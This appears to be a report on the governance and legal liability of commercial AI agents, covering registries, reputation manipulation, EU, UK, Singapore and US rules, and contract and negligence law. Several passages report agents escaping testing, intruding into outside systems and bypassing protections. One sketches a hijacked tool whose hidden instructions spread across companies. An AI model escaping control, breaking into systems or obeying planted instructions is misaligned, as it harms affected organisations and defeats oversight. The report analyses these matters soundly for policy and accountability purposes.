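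The comparison with card networks fails where it matters most to the retailer. A payment message has a few fields with settled meanings, whereas an agent's order can contain almost anything. The payment would have looked normal because $120,000 was the correct price for 1,000 cases. US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments, but the retailer is a business and its own agent placed the order. Card networks also depend on banks to check merchants before admitting them, but nobody does this for a newly downloaded open-source agent.

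### Registries and certificates

In an open environment, a company can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions. If it wants the agent to do more, it needs a way to find and check counterparties. In either case, Reid and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent can put at risk with an unknown counterparty.

A registry lists agents, how to reach them and who runs them. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until mid-May. They found more than 170,000, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and a live service address, so a buyer can learn very little from a listing alone.

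*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate for a single deployed agent. It states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. At the lowest level of certification, the company compiles the evidence itself. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the same tests. The certificate expires after a set period, or earlier if the company makes a material change, such as switching to a new model or weakening a control.

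This is a working draft and has had no trial. Its narrow scope is sensible because testing one configuration provides little evidence about another. But that scope also means P's certificate could be entirely accurate without showing that S and P understand "1,000" differently.

Certifiers also need to be checked. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A seal that is easy to get is most attractive to businesses that would fail a proper inspection.

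### Cheap identities and reputation

A reputation score summarises how an agent has treated others. It is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities and uses them to praise itself. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but a reputation score is unreliable if it counts each of them as a separate opinion.

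The opposite trick is whitewashing, in which an agent's owner abandons an identity with a bad record and starts again. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that cheap identities force everyone to distrust newcomers. The threat of a bad record deters an owner from cheating a customer out of $5,000 only if replacing the identity costs more than that. When registration costs a few cents, nearly all of the replacement cost has to come from business lost while nobody trusts the new identity, and honest newcomers lose the same business.

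ERC-8004 also has a reputation registry, but its ratings are easy to manipulate. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it, and the owner can still do so from a new account. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent. The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

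Limiting ratings to a maximum of v helps less than one might expect. To raise an average of m over n ratings to a target of τ, an attacker needs

k = n(τ − m)/(v − τ)

ratings at the maximum, rounded up. For an agent with ten ratings that average 80 out of 100, reaching 90 takes ten fake ratings. At the median price on Base, they would cost less than three cents in total. For the median agent on each blockchain, one was enough.

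Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups because their accounts had received their first funds from a common source. This evidence is indirect, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. When the researchers removed the flagged reviewers' ratings, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no ratings left.

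### Making trust expensive to fake

One remedy is to count only payments that an attacker cannot make to itself. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from businesses that the buyer already pays. Suppose the retailer has paid a translation service $100. Another customer has paid the same service $60 and an unfamiliar search agent $40. In the basic version of the method, this chain gives the search agent $40 of trust, the smallest of the three amounts. To fake this chain, an attacker would have to spend $40 at the real translation service and would not get it back.

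The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital currency used in most of these payments. They tested their method on records of 66 million payments by agents, with simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers. One version's top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers. Manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of those buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for the standard method, which recommends what similar customers use.

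This is an improvement, but mostly for small purchases. The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, and 20% of that is about $7.50, which is very little to spend for a chance at a $12,000 order. The attacker's payment to the translation service would also count with that service's other customers. The method measures what buyers choose, which may differ from what serves them well. A new provider that shares no customers with the buyer's existing suppliers gets no rating.

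*AgentValve* (2026) argues that a global reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer's agent can lose. A good record on one-cent payments should not be enough to allow a $15,000 payment, so the limit has to come from something other than the score.

A deposit is money that a company forfeits if its agent does harm. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes one in a theoretical model of a single agent, where it also signals the company's confidence in that agent. In the earlier example, a deposit of more than $5,000 would remove the gain from cheating one customer, and an honest newcomer could offer it instead of waiting months to build a record. But an agent that deals with ten such customers at once would need a deposit of more than $50,000. Someone also has to decide when the company forfeits the money, and a convincing false complaint could cost the company a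 lot.

### Central or decentralised registries

A central registry can check applicants, remove a dangerous agent and tell everyone at once. It can also be convenient; for example, agents that a company builds with certain Microsoft tools appear automatically in Microsoft's Entra directory (*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, 2025). In a decentralised system, anyone can join without permission, but there is no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly help, though Reid and colleagues consider them a poor fit for agents that run for months.

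A central registry is risky because its operator may have its own agents to promote. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts that platforms can have good reasons to restrict agents, such as fraud, privacy and the load on their systems. But a ban on all agents, including those that users have authorised, may also protect the platform from competition. Platforms have already sued agent developers to keep their agents out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that people who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, and that a platform should disclose its restrictions and tie them to concrete harms.

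A registry can shut out rivals without banning them. Chan and colleagues point out that a restaurant cannot transfer its Yelp profile to Google, and a developer has the same problem if its agent's record is stuck on one platform. Deposits and fees for independent tests also burden small developers most, while a large company would hardly notice them.

Power can be concentrated even in a decentralised system. The top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the registered agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Part of the concentration comes from platforms that register agents for others.

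A federation of registries seems the best compromise for most commercial uses. Several operators would recognise one another's entries under published admission rules, with a right of appeal. A basic listing could be free, with stricter checks for larger transactions. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a registry that can be federated, centralised or run on a shared ledger, so the choice need not depend on the technology. The harder part is getting competing operators to honour each other's suspensions.

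### Sharing incident reports

Companies tend not to share incidents they discover internally. If S's search agent had dropped case sizes from other buyers' offers, each buyer might have investigated the same fault separately. A shared report could have prompted the retailer to require a unit of sale in every offer. Reid and colleagues therefore want shared-rule agreements to make reporting compulsory and include a joint plan for incidents that affect several participants.

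Chan and colleagues suggest that agents in open environments could file reports. An agent may deal with another that runs on somebody's own computer, where no provider can monitor it. However, someone, perhaps a competitor, could submit a flood of plausible but false reports. It would help to verify the identities of those who report and require them to attach evidence of the transaction.

Companies also fear for their reputation. Aviation reduces this fear with confidential reporting, which lets the whole industry learn from a mistake. But to get its money back, the retailer needs to know that S was responsible. Companies can meet both aims by sending an anonymised account to the shared system and keeping the original records for the dispute. This would probably require a legal duty, because a company that expects to lose the dispute has little reason to keep its records. Chan and colleagues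 likewise expect that accountability will require some government intervention.

### Gaps that no one can close alone

Some of the infrastructure needed to govern agents has no obvious provider. An agent platform can issue identities to its own customers' agents, but it has no incentive to do so for agents that people run themselves. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for such identities are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists. No reputation system in use both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise too much weight when they summarise feedback.

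Nobody can watch all the agents. A marketplace operator sees only its own traffic, so a group of agents could build up money or influence across many marketplaces without standing out in any of them. Methods for combining what several companies each see are at an early stage.

The most urgent gap is probably that no one can stop a failure that spreads across platforms. Suppose an attacker takes over a popular tool in a public registry, and agents at dozens of companies pass on its hidden instructions. Each operator can block the tool on its own system, but none can halt it everywhere or coordinate the repairs. An operator that paused other companies' business to contain the attack might also be liable for the interruption, even if pausing was the right decision. A standards body could write a procedure for containment and repair, but only lawmakers can settle whether the operator would be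 liable.

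## What must companies that build or deploy agents do under current rules?

If the retailer, Company S and Company P operated in the European Union, none of them would have broken the EU's AI Act by leaving out the case size or the spending limit. The Act's strictest duties don't start until December 2027, and they cover only certain uses of AI, which don't include buying stock. The binding rules already in force mostly apply to makers of large AI models and companies that handle personal data. The guidance that deals most directly with agents, from Singapore and the US agency NIST, is voluntary.

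### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the AI Act does not expressly address agents, but the Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include them. The definition covers software that works with some autonomy and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, argues that this neutral wording means the Act needs no update for agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). The Commission's help desk was more cautious in April 2026, describing its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

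A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. If the retailer bought its ordering agent from a software company, that company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. Company P is both if it built its checkout agent and runs it under its own name. The company that trained the underlying language model is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties.

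### When an agent counts as high-risk

An agent can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. These purposes include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. An agent used for a listed purpose can avoid the high-risk classification if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. For example, an agent that books interview rooms would probably avoid it, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

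Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its technology, which makes agents that can do almost anything hard to classify. Under draft Commission guidance described in Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the provider of an agent platform should exclude high-risk uses consistently in its technical documents, marketing and contracts. Otherwise, the platform counts as high-risk. If a customer ignores the exclusion and uses the platform to rank applicants, the Act treats that customer as the provider.

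Sources give different start dates for the high-risk duties because the plan changed. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. The Commission then proposed to start the duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). That was six days before the original deadline, so guides written earlier in the year often give the wrong start date.

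| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, and most duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and the marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
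| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms both high-risk dates, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the December 2026 and December 2027 dates. The delay gives standards bodies time to write technical standards, and companies that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act.

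A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because companies often replace the underlying model or add tools, and either could count as a significant change.

### Logs, oversight and incident reports

A high-risk agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the Act does not specify which fields to record. A company could therefore comply without recording the principal or the permission behind each handoff. Six months of logs is also short for a hiring agent whose bias might take years to notice.

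The provider must design the agent so that people can understand its limits, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that gave one reviewer 600 requests an hour would struggle to show that it had provided this support. A stop button that left sub-agents running would probably be inadequate too, although the Act does not specify whether the button must also stop sub-agents run by another company.

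Providers must report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. Even if the ordering agent were high-risk, the retailer's $90,000 loss probably would not count as a serious incident, because the mistake cost money but did not damage property.

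### An agent that chooses its own tools

Suppose the retailer buys an agent to shortlist job applicants, which is a high-risk use. While it is running, the agent finds another company's CV-scoring agent in a public registry and sends it 200 applications. Nobody at the retailer or the provider had heard of the scoring agent.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company whose tools or components the system uses. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. If the scoring agent is a commercial service, the provider needed an agreement with the company that supplies it, even though the provider did not know that company existed.

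The provider must also assess the system before selling it. If a later change was not part of that assessment and affects compliance, it may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. A provider can assess an agent with ten known tools, but not with every tool that might appear in a registry.

The scoring agent's maker may have duties too. If it sells the agent for recruitment, it is the provider of a high-risk system. But if its documents exclude recruitment, the shortlisting agent has used the scoring agent for a purpose its maker ruled out. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider, so the retailer could take on a provider's duties because of a choice that no employee made. However, a court might decide that a tool call is not the kind of change the Act covers.

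Data protection law raises a similar problem. It requires a company to have a contract with any firm that processes personal data on its behalf, and here the agent sent out 200 people's CVs without one.

The practical way to comply is to limit a high-risk agent to a fixed list of approved tools and other agents, and to sign agreements with their operators in advance. This removes much of the benefit of letting an agent search for the best service, but it is hard to see how a company could comply if its agent could choose any tool or agent.

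### Duties on the makers of models

Providers of general-purpose models must already give technical information to companies that build on their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect their models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, and notes that companies use general-purpose models in agents. These duties apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to the retailer.

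The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. By 1 September, it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their agents' intrusions into other organisations' systems. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked leading developers about outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

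On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

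### The dispute over the research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly doesn't cover such testing, and that an escaped agent can hardly be called "put into service". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions from a Euronews report.

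The official's argument fits the purpose of the Act better than its wording. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, and harm to Hugging Face's European customers does not amount to a release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and that definition is a poor fit for a break-in.

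The Commission may have a better argument. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. This argument is strongest against a company whose escaped model was already on sale in the EU, or was a version of one that was. If the model was entirely new and unreleased, Scannell's reading is stronger.

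### Data protection in the UK

UK data protection law applies whenever an agent handles information about identifiable people. It would barely affect the retailer's order, which consists of product codes and prices, but it would cover the agent that handled job applications. The law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which acts on the controller's behalf. It becomes unclear which company holds which role when agents from several companies each decide part of what happens to the data.

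In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". The ICO added in *Next steps* that readers should not treat the report as guidance.

On 8 October, the ICO opened a call for evidence that sets out how it currently thinks the law applies to agents. The document creates no new obligations but will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The call contains 30 requests for evidence on six themes, with eight on transparency, more than on any other theme (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The ICO wants to see, for example, logs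 that record an agent's identity beside its actions, records that reveal tampering, and summaries of whose data an agent used. It also asks what developers should tell deployers so that deployers can work out who is the controller and who is the processor.

The ICO has also made enquiries about recent tests and deployments of agents, some of which bypassed protections or reached outside systems. It contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries do not establish that anyone broke the law. The ICO's later report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, applies existing law to agents in online advertising, including those that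 shop for consumers.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but it addresses agents much more directly than the AI Act does. It lists four things deployers should do.

First, companies should assess and limit the risks before an agent starts work. The risk depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Deployers should give the agent only the tools and data it needs and arrange a way to take it offline if it malfunctions. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or another agent that is accountable for it.

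Second, people should remain meaningfully accountable. Deployers should divide responsibilities among their own teams and agree on them with outside suppliers. They should also decide which actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, need a person's approval, and check whether those approvals work.

Third, deployers should use technical controls throughout an agent's lifecycle. They should test whole workflows as well as single agents, introduce agents gradually and monitor them afterwards. Fourth, they should tell users what an agent can do and what users remain responsible for, and train staff who work with it.

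A retailer that followed this advice would probably have required approval for a $120,000 payment. It might also have found the problem with case sizes, but only if S and P had joined its tests. The framework can't compel them to join, and companies that ignore it face no penalty.

### NIST's initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three aims. NIST wants industry to develop standards for agents, with the US leading in international standards bodies. It also supports open protocols that let agents work together, such as MCP, and promotes research into agents' security and identity.

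Early in the initiative, NIST mostly sought input. It asked for information about security threats to agents and ways to counter them, published its paper on agent identity, and planned listening sessions on healthcare, finance and education. The initiative has not yet produced a finished standard for companies to adopt for their agents.

A National Law Review article predicts that NIST's voluntary guidance will become compulsory in practice, as regulators adopt it and claimants cite it as the standard of reasonable care. This has some precedent, since NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework later appeared in state law and procurement requirements. But the article dates from the initiative's first weeks, and its prediction assumes NIST will publish guidance specific enough to cite.

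### US states and China

Nearly every US state has a law on electronic transactions that refers to "electronic agents", a term from the 1990s for programs that act without a person's review. These laws help determine whether an automated deal is binding, but do not require a company to log or supervise its agents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties in advance on developers of the most advanced models. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and all of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground.

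The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. This shows that a regulator can investigate agents without a law specifically about them.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, do not mention agents. They apply to companies that offer the public a service for generating text, images, audio or video, so they would cover the providers of many consumer agents. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and report it. The measures regulate the content a service produces and have little bearing on whether an agent may spend money or hand work to another agent.

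### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Does it bind? | Identity | Logs | Human oversight | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No identifier for each agent | Automatic, kept for at least six months | Competent people with authority and support | Stop button or similar procedure |
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Yes, now | No identifier for each agent | Records of serious incidents | No set procedure for each action | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
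| UK data protection law | Yes, for personal data; guidance on agents is in preparation | ICO is seeking evidence | ICO is seeking evidence, including on tamper-evident records | People can ask for human intervention in significant automated decisions | ICO can order a company to stop using data |
| Singapore's framework | No | Own identity, linked to whoever answers for the agent | Monitoring and logging | Approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | A way to take agents offline |
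| NIST's initiative | No | Main subject of its work so far | Under study | Studying how to link actions to approvals | Studying how to withdraw access |

The two non-binding regimes have the most extensive provisions on identity. A company can make their advice binding on its partners by writing it into a contract. If the retailer chose S and P in advance, it could refuse to deal with them unless they agreed to give each agent an identity, keep logs that the retailer could inspect after a loss, and stop an order when told to.

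## Who pays under existing law when an agent causes harm?

Contracts can secure logs and stop buttons in advance, and they are also the retailer's best chance of recovering its $90,000. Someone whom an agent injures, or whose property it damages, can often sue in negligence or under product liability law without a contract. A business that has only lost money usually can't, so it depends on what the other companies promised.

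### Why nobody can sue the agent

Courts can order only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, to pay damages. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no property or legal duties of its own, so a claimant has to attribute its actions to a person or company, such as the user, the deployer or the developer.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how English courts would apply existing law to harm caused by AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by a senior judge, published this statement in July 2026. It is not legally binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies. Its main conclusion is that existing English law is flexible enough to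 deal with harm from AI, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* by Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters. The statement covers only unintended harm. Very few such cases have reached the courts, so much of it is an expert forecast of what judges would decide.

### Contract

A claimant who relies on a contract must show that the contract exists, that the other party broke it and that the breach caused the loss. With few exceptions, the claimant can claim only against companies that signed or accepted the contract. The claimant often doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a seller promises 1,000 units and delivers 900, it has broken the contract however hard it tried.

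The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no special difficulty in applying contract law to AI, because companies can set performance standards and divide the risks as they like. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, which describes the taskforce's draft statement, calls contract the "primary – and often sole" basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain.

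Autonomy causes more trouble when the dispute is over whether an agent made a binding contract, which the UK statement expressly leaves out. The US state laws on electronic agents generally recognise contracts made between two companies' programs. They also let an individual undo certain mistakes made while dealing with a seller's software, but this would not help the retailer because it is a company and left the purchase to its own software.

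The retailer could instead argue that it never meant to buy 1,000 cases. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, the sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The parties had previously negotiated by the piece, so the buyer must have realised the offer was a mistake, and the court refused to hold the sellers to it. The retailer would similarly have to show that the seller knew, or must have known, that the order was wrong. An order for 1,000 cases from a shop that normally takes 100 might have alerted a salesperson, but perhaps no salesperson saw it.

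In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled the trades. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He did not know that buyers would be trading by mistake, so the trades were valid and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. This approach suited a program that always gave the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model may agree to terms that no programmer considered, and it is much less clear whose knowledge should count in that case, or at what moment.

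### A chatbot's wrong answer

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow applications after the trip.

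In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the chatbot's misleading statement as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada denied responsibility for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site, because customers cannot know that one page is more reliable than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

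The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada presented little evidence. Still, the UK taskforce reached a similar view. According to Whittaker, a company will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. A deployer that lets an agent make offers or quote prices in its name should expect the same liability.

### Negligence

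A claimant can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Because the agent itself cannot be negligent, the claimant must show that a person or company was careless, for example by granting the agent too many permissions, skipping tests or ignoring warnings.

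According to the UK statement, careless users of AI and developers of applications built for a narrow purpose are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test properly. Professionals must take reasonable care in choosing and checking AI tools, and could eventually be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

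The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. This is consistent with the more lenient treatment of general-purpose models, because a company that sells an agent to work unsupervised has chosen that use, while the maker of the underlying model may not know about it. A company that makes the model and sells the agent, as OpenAI does, would find it harder to rely on this distinction.

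Developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously unless that harm was unforeseeable. They are much less exposed to liability when a criminal misuses the system. Unforeseeability is a weaker defence than it sounds, because English courts ask whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact chain of events.

To decide causation, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. This test works for the purchase as it happened, but it fails if two faults were each enough to cause the harm. If Company S's agent omitted the case size and P's agent would have ordered cases regardless, each company could truthfully say that the order would have gone wrong without its fault. The final UK statement gives more attention to an alternative test, whether the defendant "materially contributed" to the damage.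 Even so, the Law Gazette reports that the drafters foresee possible "liability gaps" where a claimant cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. Logs and replays could provide that proof in some cases.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its text appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cites cases in which AI encouraged children to harm themselves, but the law's wording also covers agents.

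The law does not make anyone liable automatically. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant must still prove that:

- the defendant owed a duty and did not use ordinary care
- this failure caused the harm, and harm of that kind was foreseeable
- the claimant suffered a loss for which the law allows compensation

The defendant can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. Company P, for instance, could not defend itself by saying that its agent chose to buy 1,000 cases, but it could say that the retailer's agent never passed on the spending limit.

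Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The ban will be hard to apply, because a defendant who can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own may argue instead that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did. The statute bars only the first argument, though both rely on much of the same evidence. Its main effect is probably to stop a company from using the agent's autonomy as a complete defense, so the court has to examine how the company tested and limited the agent.

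### Vicarious liability and agency law

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a wrong and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the job. The taskforce concludes that this rule does not extend to AI agents, because only a legal person can commit the original wrong. The rule still applies when an employee uses an agent carelessly.

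Oddly, a company may therefore reduce its liability by replacing an employee with an agent, even if the danger to visitors stays the same. Suppose a warehouse worker carelessly drives a forklift into a visitor. The employer pays, even if it trained and supervised the worker perfectly. If an agent was driving the forklift instead, the visitor has to show that the company was careless or the product was defective.

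A company or public body cannot escape liability this way for duties that the law forbids it to delegate. A hospital trust in England's National Health Service, for example, owes such a duty to its patients, so it cannot avoid liability by blaming a third-party developer for a defective AI tool. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce expanded its discussion of these duties after the consultation.

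Agency law has a similar limit. An agent is a person who can make binding deals for a principal, either because the principal gave them authority or because the principal led the other side to believe they had it. A human buyer who exceeds a $15,000 spending limit may have to compensate the seller if the principal is not bound. Software has no authority in this sense and cannot compensate anyone, so courts have to treat its messages as those of the company that deployed it.

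However, a company that runs an AI agent can itself be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened candidates for many employers. A federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025, the court allowed the age-discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of a much larger group. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither found that Workday had discriminated.

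If a court took the same approach to the purchase, Company P might be the retailer's agent, which would require it to follow instructions and take reasonable care. P never received the spending limit, so it did not disobey it. The retailer would have to argue that a careful buyer would have asked whether "1,000" meant units or cases before spending $120,000.

### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person sue the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, product liability currently covers AI built into physical products such as robots, but probably not pure software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the Act.

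US law varies by state, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the product was defective.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The developer of an agent counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component, such as a language model, may also be liable. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software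 into its product is still responsible for that product.

Suppose a family's heating agent switches off the boiler during a frost and the pipes burst. To obtain the manufacturer's logs, the family must first present enough facts to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.

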